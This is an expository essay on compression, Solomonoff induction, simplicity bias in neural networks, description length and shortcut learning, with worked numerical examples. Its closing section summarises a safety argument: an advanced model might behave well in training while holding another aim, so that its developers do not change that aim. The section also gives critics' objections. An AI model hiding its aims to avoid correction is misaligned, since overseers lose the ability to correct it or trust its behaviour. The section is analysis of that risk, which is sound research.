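| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
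| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

(The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4 for images and 16.4 for speech.) The small transformer more than doubled the size of the images and speech, so predicting text well is not enough to compress other kinds of data. Chinchilla beat the specialised formats on both, although it processed only 2,048 bytes at a time and its weights stayed fixed. It must have inferred the patterns of each image or recording from the earlier bytes.

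### Counting the size of the model

The last column includes the size of the model, because the receiver needs it to decode the data. Chinchilla's 70 billion weights, at 2 bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes, which is 140 times the size of the data. Chinchilla saves about 0.15 gigabytes more than LZMA2 per gigabyte of text, so it would have to compress about 950 gigabytes of similar text before the savings outweighed the size of its weights. Delétang and colleagues found that each amount of data has an optimal model size, beyond which extra weights take up more space than they save.

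Newer codes are shorter. The requential code of Qiu and colleagues used about 1 bit per weight for models with up to a billion weights. If a 70-billion-weight model could be coded at that rate, about 60 gigabytes of text would be enough.

*Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) describes a way to send the training data without sending the weights. The sender encodes the first batch with the untrained network, takes one training step on that batch, encodes the second batch with the updated network, and so on. The receiver starts from the same initial weights and takes the same training step after decoding each batch, which gives it the network needed to decode the next one. The length of the message is the length of the training program plus the sum of the losses during training. Suppose a model with a billion weights is trained once on 20 billion tokens, with a loss that averages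 4 bits per token and ends at 3.7. Encoding the data this way takes 80 billion bits, compared with 90 billion for sending the final weights at 16 bits each and then the data encoded with them.

This gives an exact but one-sided relation to Solomonoff's universal predictor. The training program is short and predicts the data, so by dominance the universal predictor's total loss is at most the length of that program plus the network's total loss over the training run. The network therefore cannot do much better than the universal predictor, but it could do far worse.

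### Description length as a training objective

Ordinary training reduces only the bits needed to encode the data, while MDL also counts the bits needed to encode the weights. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Peter Shaw and colleagues propose training objectives that count both. They call an objective asymptotically optimal if, in the limit as the bounds on the network's resources grow, the network that minimises it compresses any data set to within a fixed number of bits of the best possible. This number plays the same role as the length of the translator in the invariance theorem and can be just as large. They prove that such objectives exist for transformers, using the fact that transformers can simulate a universal machine.

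They also constructed a version that gradient descent can optimise. It encodes the weights with a mixture of bell curves that adapts during training, so weights that cluster around a few values take few bits. On an algorithmic task, this objective favoured a low-complexity solution that generalised well, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find it. As with Musat's theorem, the result is about the best weights, which training may never reach.

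### Why training on many tasks gives a Bayesian predictor

Another route to Solomonoff induction leaves the objective alone and changes the data. Suppose we generate millions of training sequences from the earlier mixture of "all ones", "alternating" and "fair coin", choosing each source with probability equal to its prior weight. Of the sequences that begin with a 1, 64.3 per cent continue with another 1, so a network with the lowest possible loss must predict a second 1 with probability 0.643, as the Bayesian mixture does. Nobody has programmed Bayes' rule into the network, and its weights are fixed after training, but its predictions shift as if it were updating a prior.

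Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, state the general result. If ξ is the mixture that generates the training sequences and ρ is the network's predictor, then

$$\text{expected loss of } \rho = H(\xi) + \mathrm{KL}(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$$

The entropy H(ξ) does not depend on the network, and the divergence is zero only if ρ and ξ agree. Researchers call this meta-learning because training produces a predictor that learns from each new sequence. If the sources are all possible programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, the best predictor is Solomonoff's.

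### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) put this into practice. They generated random programs in a minimal seven-instruction language, ran each for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and kept at most 256 symbols of output. These limits make the distribution computable. They also proved that one can favour programs with interesting output without losing universality in the limit, which agrees with Sterkenburg's representation theorem. In their language, this raised the yield of such programs 137-fold.

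They trained five kinds of network in three sizes, each on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences. The networks included transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. Since nobody can compute the ideal predictor, the researchers also trained networks on two simpler kinds of data:

| Training data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sources in which the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits | Context tree weighting, the exact Bayesian mixture for these sources | The largest transformers and LSTMs match it |
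| 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string | The correct answers | The largest transformer is clearly the best |
| Random programs | An upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss | All networks beat it |

The first result is the strongest because the ideal is known there and the networks reached it. The limit in the last row comes from the prior probability of the program that produced each sequence, after removing instructions that have no effect. Beating this limit is an achievement because the networks were not given the program. But the universal predictor sums over all programs with the same output, so its loss may be well below the limit, and the networks could still perform much worse than it does.

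Networks trained on random programs also did somewhat better than chance on the algorithmic tasks, though the researchers call the increase in accuracy small. When they tested networks on sequences of 1,024 symbols instead of 256, the transformers failed on the sources in the first row, and the LSTMs performed best.

### Letting a second network choose the programs

Most random programs produce dull output. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) replaced random sampling with a generator, a network that learns which programs to write. The generator and the learner both start with random weights. In each round, the generator writes programs, a universal machine runs them, and the learner trains on the output.

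The researchers reward a program if its output pushes the learner's weights in the direction they have moved over the second half of the run so far. They do not reward output for being hard to predict, because the generator could earn that reward by inserting random bytes. Output that the learner already predicts well produces almost no push, and noise should push in unrelated directions. A penalty keeps the generator close to a prior that favours short programs.

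The learner never trained on natural data, yet its loss on text, images, speech and music fell predictably as the researchers used more computing power. The loss fell much more slowly when the programs came from a fixed Solomonoff-style prior. By round 512, the generator had written programs for Fibonacci-like, quadratic and cubic sequences. Random sampling would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average to produce each of these, and the researchers found no recognisable family except arithmetic sequences in 164 million random programs.

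The learner also solved new tasks from examples in its context. Given enough examples, it almost always reversed strings, looked up associations and simulated a stack correctly, while the learner trained on the fixed prior showed little of this ability. Training on random grammars gave better results on text and code, but worse ones on images, speech and music.

All the models had fewer than 25 million weights, and the researchers used natural text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so natural data had some influence. The comparison with the fixed prior is still informative because both methods draw on the same space of programs and differ only in how often they choose each one. Covering every program was therefore not enough to make training efficient, just as dominance alone does not determine how soon a Bayesian mixture predicts well.

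### What a small error can cost

No trained network reaches the lowest possible loss. Li and Teng work out what happens if its expected loss exceeds the minimum by η bits over the whole sequence. Let S be the total expected squared error of its predictions (counting both possible next bits). Averaged over sources drawn from the training prior, S rises by at most η ln 2. For one particular source μ with prior weight w, however, the guarantee is only

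$$S(\mu, \rho) \lesssim 1.1\left(\log_2 \frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

If η = 0.01 and a source has a weight of 2^−20 (about one in a million), the average rises by less than 0.007, which is too small to show up on any benchmark. The exact mixture's total error on this source is at most about 14, but the upper bound for the network is about 11,500.

Errors of this order can occur on a rare source even when the network is nearly perfect on average. Suppose the source begins with a string that appears in only one training sequence in a million. The network could guess at random for 10,000 steps after that string and add only 0.01 bits to its expected loss. Li and Teng prove that for a universal prior, infinitely many sources allow errors that grow in proportion to η/w.

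The same analysis suggests that it would help to add data on important tasks that are rare in the original mix. If a family of tasks makes up a share λ of the training data, the extra error on that family is at most on the order of log(1/λ) + η/λ. Raising the share from one in a million to one in a hundred reduces η/λ from 10,000 to 1. This fits Cowsik and colleagues' finding that the choice of programs matters so much.

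### Learning within a prompt

The argument about many tasks also applies to large language models, although they learn from mixed human text rather than from random programs. A web page, a poem and a list of translations come from different sources, and a model that predicts all of them well must infer the kind of source from the first lines. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that one could see this ability as a sign that the model roughly approximates Solomonoff induction. Ebtekar and colleagues cite similar arguments by others.

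Some of the behaviour looks like Bayesian updating over rules. When Cowsik and colleagues gave their learner examples of addition, it first predicted common bytes, then copied earlier ones, and then its predictions became less confident after several wrong answers. After about four examples it began to predict the four low-order bits of the sum correctly, and by the eighth it also predicted the high-order bits correctly. A mixture that shifts its weight from "copy" to "add" would behave similarly.

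Other accounts explain learning in context by a specific mechanism. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a transformer that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. They found that these heads form at the same point in training as models become much better at using their context. In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that simplified attention layers can carry out steps of gradient descent on the examples in a prompt. Neither account excludes the Bayesian one, which describes what the network predicts, not how it computes the predictions. But much of the improvement on long texts could come from copying, and Lempel–Ziv compressors also exploit repetition while falling far short of universal prediction. The addition task is better evidence because copying cannot solve it.

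Even a model that is Bayesian about the sources in its training data does much less than Solomonoff induction. Context tree weighting, for example, is a Bayesian mixture, but it learns only patterns that depend on a limited number of recent symbols. A language model's implicit prior reflects what people write, so it differs from a prior based on program length, though it is probably more useful. The transformers' failure on longer sequences also counts against the strong claim, since a universal predictor does not get worse when a sequence passes 256 symbols.

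### Whether "approximation" rules anything out

Sterkenburg's objection, that every computable predictor approximates Solomonoff induction for some choice of universal machine, applies to these claims too. To build such a machine, take any computable predictor P, however bad. If a program begins with 0, the machine uses the remaining bits to draw a sequence from P. If it begins with 1, the machine waits for 10^30 steps and then runs the rest as an ordinary program. This machine is universal because it can still run any program after the delay. But an approximation of its universal distribution that runs each program for fewer than 10^30 steps includes only the sequences drawn from P, so after rescaling it equals P. With more steps, the approximation would eventually include all other programs, as the definition of an approximation requires.

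Every computable approximation fails to learn some computable patterns, so Sterkenburg thinks the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction amounts to little more than advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible. It would be more useful to ask which inductive bias a network has and which data suit that bias.

Some uses of the label support this complaint. In *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, Barber, Young and colleagues (2025) ask a language model for six hypotheses about a grid puzzle, then multiply each one's accuracy by a score for brevity. The longest hypothesis gets a brevity score of zero, so it has no influence even if it fits perfectly, and the regret bound does not cover it. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not universal.

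The objection is weaker against Grau-Moya and colleagues, who chose their machine before training and measured the networks' loss on its output, a test the networks could have failed. But passing it shows only that the networks predict the output of one machine's short, fast programs, and one can state that result without mentioning universality.

### Unseen inputs

Ebtekar and colleagues find Solomonoff induction a useful idealisation of modern AI systems, but they raise a different difficulty. The argument that training yields a Bayesian predictor assumes that the network matches the training distribution everywhere, though in practice it is trained on a finite sample. Each network in Grau-Moya and colleagues' main experiment trained on 64 million sequences, while 17 symbols can form about 10^315 sequences of length 256, so nearly every long context in a test is new. By the same counting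 argument as for the 19 numbers, a function that fits all the training sequences can make any predictions on the others, even if a universal prior generated the training data.

So random programs alone cannot explain why the networks predict new sequences well. The networks must already favour some ways of extending what they have seen. The tests on longer sequences support this. Transformers and LSTMs trained on the same kind of data both matched the same ideal at 256 symbols, but only the LSTMs still predicted well at 1,024.

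## Whether a simplicity bias explains generalisation

A prominent explanation of why networks predict new data well is that they favour simple functions, and that real data come from simple functions too. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, and Mingard and colleagues all defend versions of it. The argument runs as follows:

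1. Networks can express nearly any function.
2. Among the functions that fit the training data, training favours those that are simple in a language set by the architecture.
3. Real data come from functions that are simple in that language.
4. So trained networks generalise.

The finding that networks can fit random labels supports premise 1. Experiments with random weights and theorems about small weights support premise 2, though mostly for small or specially designed networks. The main dispute is about premise 3.

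### A large class with a soft preference

Wilson calls the combination of premises 1 and 2 a soft inductive bias, because the learner prefers some hypotheses without ruling any out. The idea does not depend on neural networks. Take a polynomial of high degree, write w_j for the coefficient of x^j, and choose the coefficients that minimise

$$\text{misfit to the data} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

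With γ = 2, a coefficient of 1 on x adds 2 to the penalty, while the same coefficient on x^15 adds 32,768. If the data lie on a straight line, the learner finds the line, although countless curves also pass through the points. Otherwise, it uses higher powers only as far as it needs to fit the data. Wilson compared a penalised polynomial of degree 15 with ordinary polynomials of degrees 2 and 15 on three problems, and the penalised one did at least as well as both at every amount of data. A penalised polynomial of degree 150 could fit pure noise perfectly and still gave sensible curves for structured data, the same behaviour that had seemed strange in neural networks.

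The same approach works for symmetries. A convolutional network's design forces it to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image. Wilson reports that a preference for a symmetry often works as well as a constraint, even with little data, and works much better when the symmetry holds only approximately. Vision transformers have no such constraint, yet after training they can satisfy this symmetry more closely than convolutional networks do.

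The argument also offers an explanation of double descent. Once a class of functions is large enough to fit the training data perfectly, fit no longer distinguishes between the best candidates, so the preference for simplicity determines which is chosen. Enlarging the class further adds candidates without removing any, so the simplest perfect fit is at least as simple as before. Whether that function also predicts better depends on premise 3.

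Noisy labels complicate this explanation, because a function that fits every mislabelled example cannot be simple as a whole. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe an answer from Peter Bartlett and colleagues, who studied linear models and simplified networks. Bartlett's group analyses the fitted function as the sum of a simple part, which does the predicting, and a "spiky" part, which matches the noise at the training points and does little harm to predictions elsewhere.

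Mingard and colleagues offer simplicity only as a reason why very large networks generalise at all. They expect other biases, including those of the optimiser, to matter when explaining why one well-tuned network does better than another.

### Evidence that real data are simple

Goldblum and colleagues test premise 3 by compressing labels. Arithmetic coding turns a trained classifier into a code for the labels, and a receiver who has the inputs also needs the network. This gives the limit

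$$K(\text{labels} \mid \text{inputs}) \le \text{total log loss} + K(\text{network}) + \text{small terms}$$

Suppose a classifier for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 has an average log loss of 0.5 bits per label and compresses to 50,000 bits. The labels then take about 75,000 bits, including the classifier, compared with 166,000 if written out directly. By the counting argument, the probability that random labels would compress this far is below 2^−90,000.

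Goldblum and colleagues found large savings for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and most of the tabular data sets they tried. They also proved, conversely, that if the labels are random and the data set is large enough, no network of limited size can fit them appreciably better than guessing.

One kind of network can exploit structure in very different subjects. The researchers took tables on topics such as airline delays and turned each row into a small image, with one pixel for each column. They then trained convolutional networks, a design used for photographs, on these images. Such networks detect local patterns, but here neighbouring pixels had no special connection. The networks nevertheless did well on new rows, and they could be compressed enough that an Occam bound based on their compressed size came close to their actual error.

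Another experiment combined GoogLeNet, a small image classifier that does better on CIFAR-10, with a larger vision transformer that does better on the much bigger ImageNet. A weighted mixture of the two, with a penalty on the transformer's share, did well on both datasets. This suggests that a single learner can work for small and large datasets if it favours the simpler component whenever that component is adequate.

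These results show that the labels are far from random, which is enough to set aside the no-free-lunch average over all possible functions. They are weaker evidence that the labels are simple. Labels that take 75,000 bits to describe are much simpler than random ones, but a vast number of functions have descriptions of that length, and a learner still needs a suitable preference among them. The sample is probably also biased towards learnable data sets, since researchers seldom publish ones that nobody can learn from.

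A function can also have a short program without being simple for a network. Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers use a limited amount of computation on each input, so they cannot run many of the short algorithms that would generalise well. On some problems with a simple recursive structure, transformers learn rules that work on the training examples and fail on others. Premise 3 is false for such data, because simplicity has to be measured in the network's own language.

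### The missing theorem

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the four-step explanation has a gap that classical learning theory did not. Uniform convergence, the classical guarantee for small classes, does not depend on simple rules being true more often. It supports using small classes, or giving up some fit for a simpler class, whatever the world is like.

The difference is clearest when the learner's bias is wrong. If every rule in a class of a million gets 30 per cent of new cases wrong, a learner with 50,000 examples will, with 95 per cent confidence, have a training error of at least 28.7 per cent, which shows that the class is bad. A network that can fit anything has a training error of zero whether or not its bias suits the data.

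The random-label experiment shows how much depends on premise 3, since premises 1 and 2 applied equally to the real and the random labels.

According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, proponents of the new accounts start with a mathematical property of individual functions, such as small weights, smoothness or low Kolmogorov complexity, call it simplicity, and conclude that functions with this property will predict well. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem for individual functions comparable to uniform convergence. They conclude that calling the property simplicity makes a substantial assumption about the data look like a familiar rule of method.

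For a similar reason, Sterkenburg thinks that the resemblance between a network's prior and a Lempel–Ziv compressor "can only be a starting point" for an explanation.

Wilson maintains that a suitable theorem, the Occam bound, has existed for decades. Wilson cites a 2022 result showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that a CIFAR-10 classifier with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6 per cent. Guessing would give an error of 90 per cent.

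Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such a bound is tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which is premise 3. They also note that Wilson's bound is essentially classical. Minimising it means giving up some fit for a shorter description, whereas the networks in question fit their training data perfectly.

Their answer is too strong for a trained network that compresses to a small size, because the bound then holds without assuming that the world is simple. But the bound shows only that the network will do well. Explaining why training found such a compressible network requires a fact about the data, so the objection still applies to that question.

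The classical theory also relies on an assumption about the data, because a small hypothesis class may contain no good rule, as Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge. A soft preference over all hypotheses avoids that risk, but Ebtekar and colleagues point out that it may overfit if it does not suit the problem. The classical learner's remaining advantage is that a high training error reveals a bad assumption.

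### Why real data might be simple

One defence of premise 3 is that the world itself is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss the philosopher Eddy Chen's principle that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Chen accepts that nobody can ultimately justify this principle, but argues that we must adopt some basic principle to explain how induction works and that this one is a good candidate.

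Sterkenburg and colleagues find it hard to believe the general claim that the world is simple. They add that the success of machine learning may be evidence for this claim, but that an explanation has to start from the world's simplicity and derive the success. Mingard and colleagues reason from success to the world when they suggest that the achievements of neural networks in science reflect "something deep about the structure of the natural world". That may be true, but we would need other evidence for it before we could use it to explain those achievements. Simple physical laws would not be enough in any case, because they do not supply a short rule for which photographs people call frogs.

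The way people collect data may also make the data simple. For CIFAR-10, people chose ten categories, gathered matching images and reduced each to 32 by 32 pixels. This process may leave simple patterns in the colour values a network receives, even though nobody put them there by hand, and a machine can find them by trying a very large number of candidates. This idea explains less about language models, because they train on almost any text people have put online, with little selection or arrangement.

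A third option is to make separate assumptions for separate subjects, which Sterkenburg and colleagues regard as something of a retreat. They cite Robert Batterman and James Woodward, who argue that photographs have particular statistical properties that deep networks are well suited to exploit. These include correlations among many pixels at once and regularities that follow a power law across scales. Researchers can measure these properties, so this claim is more testable than the claim that the world is simple. But it may not apply to other kinds of data, and it is unclear whether a bias towards this structure counts as a simplicity bias.

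There is evidence that the best bias varies with the task. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trace the usual bias to the ReLU activation. They find that this bias is close to the best possible for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, including learning from tables. This is consistent with the success of convolutional networks on tables, because a bias can easily beat guessing and still be worse than another bias. Ohad Shamir argued in 2022 that if a method can fit noise harmlessly on one problem, there are other problems on which it cannot.

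Networks may also match the data partly because the people who design them keep the designs that work. Choosing one design from 100 million takes only about 27 bits of information, and Goldblum and colleagues note that a near state-of-the-art image classifier fits into 280 characters of code. They calculate that if someone compared 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples, the winner's measured error would, with 99 per cent confidence, be within 3.4 percentage points of its true error. So trial and error can find an architecture whose language suits photographs without anyone knowing what makes photographs simple, provided that one of the designs suits the data and future photographs resemble past ones.

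### What accessibility adds

Ebtekar and colleagues do not deny that networks and real data both tend towards low complexity, but they ask "low complexity relative to what, and why". Goldblum and colleagues answer by appealing to past success, which cannot justify the bias a learner starts with.

Their alternative is the vantage-point theorem, which compares an ideal predictor with predictors the learner could realistically build. This allows a weaker premise 3, which requires only that at least one of those predictors does well on real data. If that is true, the ideal predictor does well too, and there is no need to explain what makes the data simple.

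This closes much of the gap for the ideal predictor, but less of it for actual networks. Ebtekar and colleagues say it is not yet known whether networks favour all short programs, or how practical training methods affect this. The theorem also gives no reason to believe the weaker premise, so it is more useful for deciding which predictor to aim for than for explaining why existing ones succeed.

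### Shortcut learning

A network can also generalise badly on data that have a simple source, if an even simpler function fits nearly as well. A standard example is a classifier trained to separate waterbirds from land birds. Most photographs of waterbirds show water, so the classifier can do well by using the background and ignoring the bird. Researchers call this shortcut learning. This works on similar photographs, but the classifier fails on a photograph of a duck in a field.

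Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the choice of feature with a two-part code. If it takes L(p) bits to describe a predictor p, and p needs on average D(p) more bits per label than the true probabilities would, then N examples cost

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

apart from a term that is the same for every predictor. The first part is a fixed cost, and the second grows with the data. A shortcut with a short description therefore wins at first, and a more accurate predictor overtakes it at

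$$N^* = \frac{L(\text{true feature}) - L(\text{shortcut})}{D(\text{shortcut}) - D(\text{true feature})}$$

Suppose that the shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.20 bits of error per photograph. That is roughly what remains if the background matches the label in 97 per cent of cases. The shape of the bird takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.05 bits, which corresponds to being right in about 99.4 per cent of cases. The preference then flips at 1,000/0.15, or about 6,700 photographs:

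| Photographs | Shortcut, total bits | True feature, total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 1,150 |
| 5,000 | 1,100 | 1,350 |
| 6,667 | 1,433 | 1,433 |
| 10,000 | 2,100 | 1,600 |
| 50,000 | 10,100 | 3,600 |

With 5,000 photographs, a learner that minimises total description length classifies the birds by background. It will be right on about 97 per cent of new photographs from the same source, so it has generalised by the standards of learning theory, but it will be wrong on almost every photograph of a waterbird on land.

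The formula also shows how the learner could be made to switch sooner. If the photographers vary the backgrounds so that only 94 per cent match the label, the shortcut leaves about 0.33 bits per photograph, and the flip comes at about 3,600 photographs. Earlier training on other images might reduce the number of bits needed to describe a bird's shape to, say, 400, which would bring the flip down to 2,000. But if every waterbird in the training set is on water and every land bird is on land, the shortcut leaves no error, so more photographs of the same kind will never make the learner switch.

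More data can make matters worse. Suppose a third predictor also recognises the places where the photographs were taken and uses information about which birds are common at each. It takes 11,100 bits and leaves only 0.01 bits of error per photograph. Beyond 250,000 photographs it has the shortest total description, although relying on familiar places may cause errors in new ones. The learner therefore relies on the bird's shape alone only between about 6,700 and 250,000 photographs. Its preference for simplicity does harm below that range, but within it keeps the learner from choosing the more complicated predictor.

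Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5. Each digit had a colour that tended to go with one of the answers. A pattern along the right edge of the image could indicate the answer more reliably, but only to a network that had memorised a bank of random patterns. Colour was therefore the simpler of the two shortcuts to learn.

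The researchers estimated the description length of each feature by training networks on data in which only that feature was informative, then adding up the extra loss before the networks had learned it. They used these estimates to predict the amount of data at which the preferred feature would change, and then trained ordinary networks on data sets of many sizes. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched gradually, perhaps because they could use both features at once near the switching point.

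This is good evidence for the trade-off, but the measure of simplicity limits what it shows about Occam's razor. A feature counts as simple here if this kind of network learns it from few examples. The experiment therefore shows that how quickly a network learns each feature alone predicts which one it will use, but not that program length, or any other measure independent of the network, would predict the same thing. The features were also designed to be easy to separate, and Marty and colleagues expect real tasks to involve mixtures of partly useful features.

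### Arguments about learned aims

Some AI safety researchers use the same inference to predict which aims an advanced model would acquire in training. A model could behave well throughout training because it has the aim its developers intended. It could also do so with almost any long-term aim, if it understands its situation and behaves well so that nobody changes that aim. These aims fit the training data equally well, so more data of the same kind would never favour the intended one, just as with the birds whose backgrounds always match. If the intended aim takes more bits to describe than some of the others, the argument goes, training will probably produce one of the others. Critics reply that nobody has measured how many bits a network's weights need to encode an aim. A model that has learned human concepts from text might need very few extra bits to represent what its developers want.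 Gradient descent might also settle on an aim before the model understands its situation, in which case the order of learning would matter more than description length. It is also unclear whether a network has an aim that one can describe separately from the rest of what it has learned. The argument needs its own version of premise 2, because the evidence for a simplicity bias in small networks and image classifiers does not establish which aims would be simple for an advanced model.
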